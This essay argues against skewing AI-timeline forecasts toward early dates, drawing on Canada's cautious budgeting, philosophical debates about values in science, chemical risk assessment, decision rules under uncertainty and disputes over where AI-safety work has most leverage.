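Canada's government deliberately skewed its budget forecasts toward caution, announced part of the skew, and published annual accounts showing how far the forecasts had missed. In 1994, after decades of deficits, the finance minister Paul Martin promised to meet his deficit targets "come hell or high water". The government started from the average of private economists' forecasts and set money aside in case they were wrong. *Prudent Budgeting and Budgetary Process Effectiveness in Canada's Federal Government* (Joyce, 2009) gives the example of the 2003 budget, which held back $3 billion a year as a contingency reserve, plus $1 billion for "economic prudence" in the first year and $2 billion in the second. Anyone who wanted the forecast without this margin could add the money back.

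The policy did what Martin wanted. In 1997–98 the government achieved its first surplus in almost 30 years, and it then ran one every year for a decade. But the budget balance kept beating the forecasts, by an average of $5.6 billion a year since 1997–98, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Concerns Over Transparency in Federal Fiscal Planning* (2006). The department attributed this partly to caution and partly to an economy that repeatedly did better than private forecasters expected.

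The government asked Tim O'Neill, a former chief economist of a large bank, to investigate. In June 2005 he told members of parliament that budgets had underestimated the balance in all ten years he examined, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2005). Errors in the economic forecasts explained a significant part of the gap in only about four of those years. He concluded that the rule against ever running a deficit had led officials to make many small, cautious choices. He said he had inferred this from the pattern of errors and had no direct evidence.

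The government usually announced a margin of about $4 billion, which was probably too small to ensure it kept its promise. O'Neill estimated that avoiding a deficit in any single year would take $7 billion to $9 billion. Joyce, a former senior official at the Treasury Board Secretariat, explains that ministers found it hard to set more aside openly because their colleagues wanted to spend it. Officials could instead add hidden margins to their forecasts of revenue, interest payments and departmental spending. The government admitted to one of these in 2000, when it said it would stop raising its interest rate forecasts for this purpose.

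Joyce thinks the hidden margins came from several places and that even the officials who assembled the budget may not have known about some of them. If so, those officials added an announced margin to figures that already included hidden ones, just as the ministry planner did with the forecaster's date.

People who used the budgets adapted. Ministers and departments had reason to expect more money than the budget showed, and Joyce argues that this made it harder for the finance ministry to refuse them. Over roughly a decade, the government made about 60 percent of its decisions on new spending and tax cuts after presenting the annual budget. When money turned up late in the year, the government could do little with it except make one-off payments, cut taxes once or repay debt. The forecasts were meant to impose discipline, but they moved much of the spending debate to after the budget, when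 fewer people could take part.

Parliament's finance committee hired its own four forecasters. O'Neill advised it to stop, pointing out that their estimates for the current year were $4 billion apart. Opposition MPs replied that they wanted numbers from people who didn't answer to the finance minister, and one accused the department of telling its political masters what they wanted to hear. The MPs had political reasons to attack the government, but after ten errors in the same direction they also had good grounds for suspicion.

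Ellen Russell, an economist at the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, tried to correct for the skew in the government's surplus forecasts. In 2005 she predicted a surplus of $6.8 billion for 2004–05 and $9.5 billion for 2005–06, while the government projected $3 billion and $4 billion. According to Joyce's figures, the first surplus was only $1.5 billion, so Russell's correction made the forecast much worse. The government later estimated the second at $8 billion, much closer to her figure than to its own earlier projection.

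The government's *Annual Financial Report* for 2004–05 shows why the correction failed that year. Revenue was $2.6 billion above forecast, as someone who suspected hidden caution would expect, but programme spending was $4.5 billion above forecast. Readers who had seen a decade of results and knew the usual direction of the error could still be badly wrong about a particular year.

Readers could account for the part of the margin that the government disclosed. A witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance that the official six-year surplus of $29.5 billion left out more than $30 billion in reserves and prudence. But readers had no such figure for the hidden margins, and partial openness didn't keep their trust. The finance department itself listed the complaint that it had built in more caution than it announced. Canada never disclosed the whole margin, so its experience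 can't show whether that would have satisfied the critics.

O'Neill recommended targeting a surplus on average over several years, which would remove much of the reason for hidden caution. In a letter included in Department of Finance Canada's *Minister of Finance Tables Study on Government's Economic and Fiscal Forecasting* (2005), he also recommended that each budget discuss the main risks to its forecast and show how accurate the department's forecasts had been over the previous ten years. Readers could then see the uncertainty and the usual direction of the errors before deciding how much margin to add.

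He told the MPs that the officials' caution was reasonable, and compared them to a traveller who leaves home much earlier for a weekly flight to Guatemala than for an hourly one to Toronto. But the traveller sets her own margin and relies on the airline to print the correct departure time. If the airline printed an earlier time to help her, she would leave even earlier. Once she found out, she would start discounting the printed times and arrive late for flights whose times were correct.

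## Whether the stakes may enter the estimate itself

A forecaster might accept that skewing her forecast often fails and still think she may try it when lives are at stake. The fifth premise of the argument for early dates is that she may. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether a scientist may let the harm an error would do affect what she reports, which is a closely related question. Some argue that she must. Their arguments justify considering the stakes when a forecaster decides what to call "soon", and sometimes when she chooses what goes into her model, but not stating a probability she doesn't hold.

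### Rudner and the threshold for "soon"

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argued that scientists can't avoid ethical judgments, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand far more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk", and Rudner's reasoning became known as the argument from inductive risk.

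The argument applies to the word "soon". Suppose a government agency must either warn hospitals that dangerous AI will arrive within five years or stay silent. If failing to give a needed warning is four times as bad as giving a needless one, the agency should warn whenever the chance of arrival by then is above 20 percent. The forecaster with a median wait of 10 years puts that chance at 24 percent, so the agency should warn. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent and the agency should stay silent. Her estimate is the same in both cases, and only the decision whether to say "soon" changes.

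Rudner is right that evidence alone can't set this threshold. But readers who don't know what it is can't tell what the warning means. If the agency announces that it says "soon" once the probability reaches 20 percent, a hospital that would rather wait for 50 percent before acting knows that the warning alone may not be reason enough to act.

Rudner also wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make. He thought making them unconsciously or haphazardly left an essential part of scientific method uncontrolled. His view therefore doesn't support a forecaster who moves her date by an amount she never discloses or never works out.

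### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a view of the consequences, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe may give one of them the wrong advice, but if she reports the probability, each can apply a suitable standard.

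Jeffrey considered applying the strictest user's standard to everyone, which is close to what advocates of an early skew propose. He rejected this because it would give the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake. He was also wary of always guarding against the worst case, since that treats nature as an opponent trying to do as much harm as possible. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said we lack an account of when it is.

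Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports 24 percent accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 24 percent, so she still has to judge whether her evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about a probability. But he counted this among the strongest objections to his own view, and admitted that textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

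Rudner's objection has some force for AI forecasters. Our forecaster could have taken another month to check the calculation behind her 24 percent, and whether she should have depends on how people will use the number. A figure for a magazine quiz needs less checking than one for a minister drafting a law. But the stakes should affect only how carefully she checks, because they give her no reason to expect a higher answer. If her estimate is still 24 percent after the extra month, the importance of the law doesn't justify writing 40.

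Officials don't always let advisers report a probability in full. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by considering how advisers have to communicate their results. Suppose a ministry asks the forecaster to tick either "under 25 percent" or "25 percent or more", and she can only narrow the chance to between 20 and 30 percent. She can reasonably tick the higher box if an underestimate would do more harm, but she couldn't if she were confident that the chance was 10 percent. She could also write her range in the margin, which would give the ministry more information than either box.

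### Choosing a model's inputs

Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that the stakes matter well before a scientist reaches a conclusion. Her main example is research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year rat study that became central to regulation. Pathologists re-examined the study's slides of female rats' livers in 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven members of the 1990 team settled their disagreements about how to classify the growths by majority vote.

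Douglas thinks pathologists have to weigh the consequences when they classify doubtful slides. Counting every doubtful growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may burden industry with needless rules, while counting none may leave the public exposed. Hiding which rats received which dose would normally keep such considerations out of the classification, but in this study visible liver damage revealed which rats had received the two highest doses, and most of the doubtful growths were in those rats.

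Scientists also had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours, but with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study couldn't have detected one extra cancer per hundred animals. The dose could have been safe, or its effect could have been too small to see. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set limits about 100 times higher than countries that assumed none existed, such as the United States.

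AI forecasters face similar choices, such as whether an AI system that needed a little human help has passed a test, which years of data to use, and whether progress will keep accelerating. In Kokotajlo's simple model from August, changing one input from his median estimate to his lower bound delayed the date by about two years. If a forecaster found two inputs equally plausible and could use only one, then under Douglas's argument she could choose the one that would do less harm if it were wrong.

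Usually, though, she can use both inputs. If she thinks they are equally likely, she can run the model with each and give the results equal weight. Using only the earlier result and presenting it as her belief would treat the harm of a late forecast as evidence that AI will arrive early. Douglas doesn't allow this, since she gives values only the indirect role of helping scientists decide which errors to risk. She agrees with Hempel that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is a bad argument, and it is just as bad to conclude that AI will arrive in 2028 because one fears it will.

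A forecaster can't use every plausible input when a model involves many choices. A model with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 versions, and she has to decide which ones to examine. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific work involves trade-offs that no formal method or general rule can resolve, and that researchers should openly recognise the values involved. A forecaster could therefore spend most of her time on the assumptions where an error would do the most harm, and say so. But she would have to look for errors in both directions, or her checking would skew the result.

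### How far hedging can go

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) replies that scientists can avoid these value judgments by claiming less. They can give a range, run several models, or state what follows from each disputed assumption. If a claim is still uncertain, they can weaken it until it is as secure as the fact that coal burns. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells a government that she can't reliably predict what its policies will do. She explains which outcomes current knowledge allows and which it rules out, then leaves elected officials to decide how much risk to take. He thinks this division of labour matters because in a democracy a handful of experts shouldn't determine collective goals.

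Betz models his approach on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. If scientists barely understand a process, the authors can say so. With better knowledge they can say whether a quantity will rise or fall, then give its order of magnitude, then a range, and at the highest level a full probability distribution.

Douglas objected that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, so scientists still have to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that a weak enough claim leaves no doubt worth worrying about. For example, an AI forecaster could say that nothing we know rules out transformative AI by 2031, with almost no risk of error.

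A minister can't do much with that sentence, because it is true whether the chance is 2 percent or 40. A narrower range would help her more, but the forecaster would be more likely to be wrong. How much of that risk to take depends on what the minister needs. Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that even the climate panel has to "translate" its findings for its readers. Betz accepts that officials may ignore heavily hedged advice, and wants more research on whether this does harm.

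The stakes can legitimately affect how precisely a forecaster states her estimate. She might choose among "possible by 2031", "between 10 and 40 percent" and "24 percent" based on what her readers need, and she would believe any of the three.

### One forecast for readers with different values

John's *Inductive Risk and the Contexts of Communication* (2015), which discusses research on neonicotinoid pesticides, argues that Rudner's reasoning doesn't apply to public communication. If so, it doesn't apply to published timelines. A scientist advising one farmer can ask which mistake would be worse for him and adjust her advice. If she addresses the public, her audience also includes the beekeeper next door, who may think the opposite mistake is worse.

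*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* reaches a compatible conclusion about public justification, the reasons that people can fairly offer one another for shared policies. It supports hedging a scientific claim when the unhedged version depends on standards that many people don't share. A forecaster who says "a 24 percent chance within five years" instead of "AI is coming soon" avoids relying on a threshold that a safety regulator and an electricity company would set differently.

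A forecaster could therefore tell a regulator in private, "Given how much harm you say a delay would do, you should be ready in 4.3 years." She would be answering the regulator's question using the regulator's values. But if she published 4.3 years as her median, she would impose those values on everyone else.

### The case for stating a false probability

John goes much further in another paper, *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), where he uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He bases this on an account of the different ways non-experts learn from experts. Denying a basic obligation doesn't make every lie acceptable, but it removes the simplest objection to a forecaster who states a probability she doesn't hold.

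The best defence of such a forecaster is that a false statement can leave people with a true belief. Suppose readers instinctively halve the probability of any disaster they have never experienced. If she thinks the probability is 24 percent, she would have to say 48 for them to believe 24. She would be correcting for a mistake in how they hear her, not replacing their values with hers. Most people also accept that lying can be right when enough is at stake, as when a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding.

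This defence requires her to know how people will interpret the number. Readers who take it at face value will believe 48 percent, twice her real estimate, and they may include the officials most used to working with probabilities. She could instead say "24 percent, which is about the chance of getting heads twice in a row", and should at least find out whether that works before lying. The comparison with the murderer also fails, because she would be deceiving the people she wants to protect.

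A forecaster who exaggerates because she expects honest numbers to make people complacent is acting on a guess about how others will handle the truth, as doctors once did when they hid cancer diagnoses to protect patients. Moore (2018), replying to John, recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90 percent of doctors would choose not to tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. Some of them feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore takes the survey as a reminder that distrust between experts and the public is often mutual. A minister given a false probability can't properly weigh AI against her other problems, just as a patient who doesn't know she has cancer can't decide how to spend her remaining time.

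Other philosophers have rejected John's position. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, reads him as permitting experts to lie to sustain public trust, and argues against it. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, thinks journalism shows the weakness of his arguments. Most people hear about AI timelines through journalists. A reporter who interviews three forecasters assumes that each is giving her own view, and if one isn't, the reporter passes the error on to thousands of readers who can't detect it.

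Defenders of honesty often appeal to trust. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that trust erodes when people suspect that someone is withholding information "for their own good". But *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. Its proposed solution is to teach people that science is fallible, not to lie to them. Still, if openness does have this effect, a forecaster who openly discusses her failed predictions may lose trust that a less honest colleague keeps, so the case for honesty can't rest on trust alone.

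A stronger objection is that every forecaster would have the same entitlement. Suppose two forecasters both believe there is a 24 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031. One worries about complacency and publishes 50 percent, while the other worries about a race and publishes 10 percent. They disagree about which danger is worse, which the minister and the public are as entitled to judge as they are. But the minister thinks they disagree about the evidence and pays for research to find out who is right. Neither forecaster can object to the other's skewed forecast without giving up the fifth premise.

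Readers can agree to receive a figure that includes a margin, as the regulator did by asking when to be ready. A forecaster can test whether she is deceiving anyone by asking whether her statement would still have its intended effect if she explained exactly how she arrived at it. An announced threshold for "soon" passes this test, and so does a model whose documentation explains why she chose a cautious input. A false median fails, because readers who know about the skew will subtract it.

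### Cautious estimates of chemical risk

American regulators have decades of experience with estimates that include a margin of safety. In 1983 the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* asked agencies to distinguish risk assessment from risk management. Assessors would estimate how much harm a chemical does, and managers would decide what to do about it. The council knew that assessment involves judgment, so where the science left several plausible assumptions, it wanted agencies to use written guidelines to choose among them.

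Agencies often chose the cautious assumption, for example that no dose of a DNA-damaging chemical is safe. Lynn (1986) describes critics who thought risk analysis contained value-laden assumptions that people missed because the numbers looked so precise.

In "The Perils of Prudence" (1986), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that cautious estimates can lead regulators to protect people less. Suppose an agency can control only one of two chemicals. Scientists have studied the first thoroughly and expect it to kill 10 people a year, or 15 on cautious assumptions. They know little about the second and expect it to kill two people a year, or 40 on cautious assumptions. An agency that compares the cautious figures will control the second chemical and save an expected two lives a year instead of 10. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to give unbiased estimates and leave any margin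 of safety to managers.

Cautious AI dates can distort priorities in the same way. Suppose a forecaster's median wait is six years for AI that can carry out major cyberattacks and 12 years for AI that can run a company, but she is much less certain about the second. If her distributions are lognormal, and the logarithms have standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.2, she gives the cyberattack AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within 4.7 years and the company-running AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within 4.4. If the two waits are independent, she thinks there is a 71 percent chance that the cyberattack AI will come first, but someone who sees only the 20 percent dates will think she expects the opposite. Those dates may be good deadlines for preparing, but they don't show which AI is more likely to come first.

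In 1989, the risk analyst Adam Finkel argued that critics of cautious assessment had assumed the estimates were too high without showing it. Assessments also contain assumptions that make chemicals look safer than they are, such as ignoring people unusually susceptible to cancer. A cautious assumption elsewhere might only cancel these out.

The mathematics also supports Finkel's case. If uncertainty about the number of deaths is lognormal and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the mean is more than seven times the median and is at the 84th percentile. An estimate that looks extremely cautious may therefore be close to the average number of deaths, which is what a regulator comparing chemicals needs.

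This second defence doesn't carry over to AI dates, because a timeline's long tail consists of late arrivals. The forecaster with a median wait of 10 years has a mean of 16.5, so leaning early moves her estimate further from the mean. Finkel's point about omissions still applies. If a model leaves out AI's help with AI research, its date may be too late even if every input is cautious. But a forecaster who knows about such an omission should correct the model, since she has no reason to think an unrelated margin will be the right size to offset it.

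The dispute didn't show that assessment can be free of values. Douglas concluded in her 1998 dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, that nobody can claim this, and that the regulatory process has to change accordingly. *Practical Values and Uncertainty* adds that good data and methods aren't enough to protect health and the environment, because regulators also have to decide whether too much or too little regulation would be more acceptable. But even if some values always remain in an estimate, an assessor can avoid adding an extra margin at every step.

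### How cautious inputs compound

Several modest margins can combine into an extreme one. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of three independent, equally uncertain, lognormal factors, such as how much of a chemical people swallow, how much of it their bodies absorb and how often the absorbed dose causes cancer. If an assessor sets each factor at its 95th percentile, the resulting estimate is near the 99.8th percentile rather than the 95th, because all three factors are unlikely to be that high at once.

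Multiplying lognormal factors means adding their logarithms, each of which follows a bell curve. The 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle of each curve, so the three margins add up to 3 × 1.645 standard deviations. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 times that of one logarithm. The total is therefore √3 × 1.645, or 2.85, of its own standard deviations above the middle, and only about 0.2 percent of the distribution lies beyond that.

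Suppose a forecaster calculates the wait for AI by multiplying the number of doublings still needed, the time each doubling takes and a multiplier for delays. Her medians are eight doublings, 10 months and 1.5, which give 120 months, or 10 years. If the factors are equally uncertain and she sets each at its 20th percentile, she gets about 4.9 doublings, 6.2 months and 0.92, which give a wait of 2.3 years. Her own beliefs imply about a 7 percent chance that AI will arrive by then.

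The table shows what happens with other numbers of factors if her overall uncertainty stays the same.

| Independent factors, each set at its 20th percentile | Percentile of the result | Published wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20th | 4.3 years |
| 2 | 12th | 3.0 years |
| 3 | 7th | 2.3 years |
| 5 | 3rd | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 0.4th | 8 months |

She chose the 20th percentile because she thought a forecast a year too late was four times as bad as one a year too early. With three factors, her result suits someone who thinks the late forecast is about 13 times as bad. With ten, it suits someone who thinks it is more than 250 times as bad. The size of the margin now depends on how many factors she split the problem into, which has nothing to do with the harm either error would do.

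The compounding is weaker if the factors tend to be high or low together, and disappears if they always are. So a forecaster who doesn't know how closely her inputs are related can't tell how large a margin she has added. She can avoid this problem by using her honest distribution for every input and reading the 20 percent date from the final result, which in this example is 4.3 years.

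## Preparing for early arrival without changing the forecast

The fourth premise of the argument for early dates is that no honest method works as well as a skewed forecast. One honest method is to leave the forecast alone and consider, when deciding what to do, that one kind of error does more harm than the other. A ministry can then spend heavily to prepare for an outcome it thinks unlikely, because being unprepared would be so bad.

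### One decision, three possible arrival dates

Suppose a ministry must choose between light preparation, moderate preparation and a crash programme, and AI will arrive in 5, 15 or 30 years. The table gives the total loss in each case, which is the harm AI does plus the cost of preparing, in arbitrary units.

| Preparation | AI in 5 years | AI in 15 years | AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 | 40 | 5 |
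| Moderate | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| Crash programme | 30 | 30 | 40 |

One adviser gives the three dates chances of 20, 40 and 40 percent. The average loss for light preparation is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.4 × 5, or 38. The average is 24 for moderate preparation and 34 for the crash programme, so she recommends moderate preparation, even though she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI will take at least 15 years.

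Another adviser gives 2, 20 and 78 percent. Her average losses are 13.9 for light preparation, 16.7 for moderate and 37.8 for the crash programme, so she recommends light preparation. The advisers agree on every loss in the table and differ only about when AI will arrive.

Much of that difference does not affect the decision. If the second adviser gradually moved her probabilities towards the first adviser's, she would switch to moderate preparation once she gave arrival in five years a 5 percent chance. Two advisers who put that chance at 6 and 20 percent could therefore recommend the same thing.

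Suppose the second adviser worries about complacency and reports the first adviser's probabilities as her own. The ministry then chooses moderate preparation, and by her actual beliefs its average loss rises from 13.9 to 16.7. She has counted the harm of being caught unprepared twice, because the table already included it.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules give different answers even for this small table.

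The statistician Abraham Wald studied the most cautious decision rule in the 1940s. Under this rule, the ministry finds the worst loss each option could lead to and chooses the option whose worst loss is smallest. The worst losses are 100 for light preparation, 50 for moderate and 40 for the crash programme, so it chooses the crash programme.

It would make the same choice if arrival in five years had a one-in-a-million chance, which is hard to defend. Under this rule, the choice can also depend on harm that none of the options affects. Suppose an unrelated disaster would add 100 to every loss if AI took 30 years. The worst losses would become 105, 115 and 140, and the ministry would switch to light preparation.

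In 1951 Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed comparing options by their regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the date on which AI arrives. If AI arrives in five years, the crash programme is best with a loss of 30, so light preparation has a regret of 70 and moderate preparation a regret of 20. The largest regrets across the three dates are 70 for light preparation, 20 for moderate and 35 for the crash programme. A ministry that wants to minimise its largest regret therefore chooses moderate preparation. The unrelated disaster wouldn't change this, because it adds the same amount to every option's loss.

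But adding an option that nobody wants can change the ministry's choice. Suppose an official suggests shutting down all AI development, with losses of 10, 60 and 90. The shutdown's largest regret is 85, so the ministry rejects it. However, it would have been the best option if AI arrived in five years, which raises the regret of every other option in that case. Moderate preparation now has a largest regret of 40, while the crash programme's is still 35, so the ministry switches to the crash programme.

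Savage later gave the best-known defence of using probabilities. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she had assigned a probability to every outcome and chosen the option with the best average result. For example, a ministry that prefers light preparation to moderate acts as if the chance of arrival within five years were below 17 percent, even if it has never named a figure. Critics reply that someone with almost no evidence has no reason to act as though she had precise probabilities, and that the decision can then depend on a number invented to satisfy the theory.

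The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 1989. Under their rule, the ministry keeps several probability distributions that it can't choose between, calculates each option's average loss under the distribution that is worst for that option, and picks the option with the lowest result. With the two advisers' distributions, these losses are 38 for light preparation, 24 for moderate and 37.8 for the crash programme, so the ministry chooses moderate preparation.

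Under this rule, the ministry's choice depends heavily on whose forecasts it admits. If it adds a third adviser who gives arrival in five years a 70 percent chance and splits the rest equally, the figure for moderate preparation rises to 40.3 and the ministry chooses the crash programme. An adviser who wanted that programme could therefore exaggerate to get it. The ministry would then be acting on a forecast that nobody believed, and could prevent this only by checking which forecasts were sincere.

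Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a more practical approach called robust decision making. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, then change the plan and test it again. In the ministry's case, a failure might be any loss above 50. If the loss from light preparation falls steadily for arrival dates between the fifth year and the fifteenth, that plan fails whenever AI arrives within about 13 years. Ministers can discuss whether that is likely enough to worry them without first agreeing on a full probability distribution.

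The result depends on what the analysts count as failure. If they lower the limit from 50 to 45, moderate preparation fails too and only the crash programme passes. They also decide which futures to simulate, and a plan can look robust because they left out the one in which it fails.

None of these rules requires a false date. A ministry that averages its losses needs the probabilities that forecasters believe. A ministry that considers only its worst possible loss or regret doesn't use probabilities, so changing a forecast from 2035 to 2030 wouldn't affect its choice. In every case, the ministry can be as cautious as it likes while the forecaster reports what she thinks.

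### Ord's case for hedging in both directions

Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published, applies this kind of thinking to AI. He warns officials against adopting whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He also warns them against waiting for experts to agree, which probably won't happen until AI is about to arrive, when only crude measures will still be possible.

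He recommends hedging, or giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, though he admits it is hard to see how their work is divided overall.

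Such a bet would mean neglecting work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have much influence. He sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so he reasons that a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have if there were no chance of AI arriving first. He once thought there was no time to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

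The discount grows with the length of the project. If the work is useful only when finished before AI arrives, the forecaster with a median wait of 10 years would value a five-year project at 76 percent of its normal worth and a ten-year project at half. So a ten-year project has to be twice as good as one whose benefits are immediate to be equally worth doing. Ord thinks many are. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

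His examples are encouraging but selective. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Hardly anyone worked on AI governance when he first heard of it ten years ago, and now hundreds of people do. But many other organisations and research fields that people tried to start in those years failed, and a fair estimate of the value of slow projects would have to include them.

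Preparing for late arrival also means preparing for a different world. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections. Today's leading AI companies may have collapsed, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore advises people who take late arrival seriously to rely less on plans that fit today's politics and to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now. Following either recommendation could do harm if AI arrives in 2028, because the people in power now would probably still be making the decisions.

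### Whether work on early arrival achieves more

In the main reply to Ord's essay, the commenter accepts that timelines are uncertain but argues that most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because their work would have more leverage then, meaning that the same effort would do more good. The commenter gives a 25 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance within five.

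Part of the case for preparing for early arrival is that few people are working on the early scenarios, and that these are more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. It is also easier to design something useful for a world much like the present one, and a near deadline may help people think concretely. Finally, the writer expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would if AI comes early.

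Other readers disputed that last claim. One pointed out that AI companies justify building powerful models quickly by saying such models are coming soon anyway, so work aimed at early arrival can make things worse. Another thought the field was hedging badly, because people researching problems other than AI alignment seldom ask how anyone would solve them if AI arrived first. That reader favoured trying to delay AI.

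Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, had already disputed the case for focusing on early scenarios. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its main point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without one would go well. The benefit is the reduction in the chance of a takeover multiplied by the value of the future without one, and both can depend on when AI arrives.

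Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the second factor separately. They assumed that almost all the value lies in reaching a nearly ideal future, and that reaching it requires four things to go right. The table gives Mia's estimates. Each one assumes that there has been no AI takeover and that everything in the rows above it has gone right.

| What must go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
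| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| People reflect well and strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

If AI research becomes automatic in 2027, progress afterwards will probably be very fast, and Mia thinks a small group would have a better chance of seizing power. If it happens in 2045, China is more likely to lead, and she thinks an authoritarian government in the lead would make extreme concentration of power more likely. The middle date avoids the worst of both. (The note gives 14 percent for 2045, but her four estimates multiply to 16.)

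Will is far more pessimistic about people's values, but he also finds the middle date best. His totals are only 4.4 percent for 2027, 6.8 percent for 2035 and 4.3 percent for 2045. Preventing a takeover is worth about 1.3 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 on Mia's figures, and about 1.5 times as much on Will's. If someone thinks the two dates are equally likely and could reduce the chance of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world, she should focus on the 2027 world only if she could reduce it there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

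Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would pass that test. Funders probably wouldn't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. With more time, a funder can build up organisations gradually, and may be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers as capable as human ones. People who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups, should focus on 2045, because their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which is more likely with longer to prepare, according to the note.

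The calculation depends on probability as well as leverage. Suppose a researcher thinks the 2035 world is twice as likely as the 2027 one. To justify concentrating on the 2027 world, she would have to achieve 2.6 times as much risk reduction there as in the 2035 world on Mia's figures, and 3.1 times as much on Will's. The reply to Ord gives early arrival a much higher probability, which explains part of the disagreement.

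Mia and Will describe many of their estimates as guesses they can't fully explain, and say that on a different day they might have found the 2027 world the most valuable. The approach also assumes a particular view of what matters. A reader who mainly wants to stop people alive today from being killed would ignore most of the table, and might prioritize early scenarios simply because they are more dangerous. Even with these doubts, greater danger doesn't by itself mean greater leverage.

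### The argument from diminishing returns

The case for preparing for early arrival predates recent short forecasts. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that safety researchers might be neglecting scenarios in which AI came within 20 years, even though almost everyone thought it would probably take 20 to 70 years.

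The argument for preparing for early arrival rests on diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work on it adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work therefore adds about ten times as much to that chance if the total will be 10 years than if it will be 100. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on safety, so each extra year of work will count for more.

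Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for the inputs. Their median estimate was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. They thought present work was 1.5 times as relevant to AI that came soon, because researchers could see more clearly what it would need. They also expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

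so an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on late arrival.

This calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more people to the field. In an alternative model, work on each problem grows exponentially, so a 1 percent increase now is still a 1 percent increase when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem instead of how much they will do in total. The colleagues thought the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On this model, work on late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

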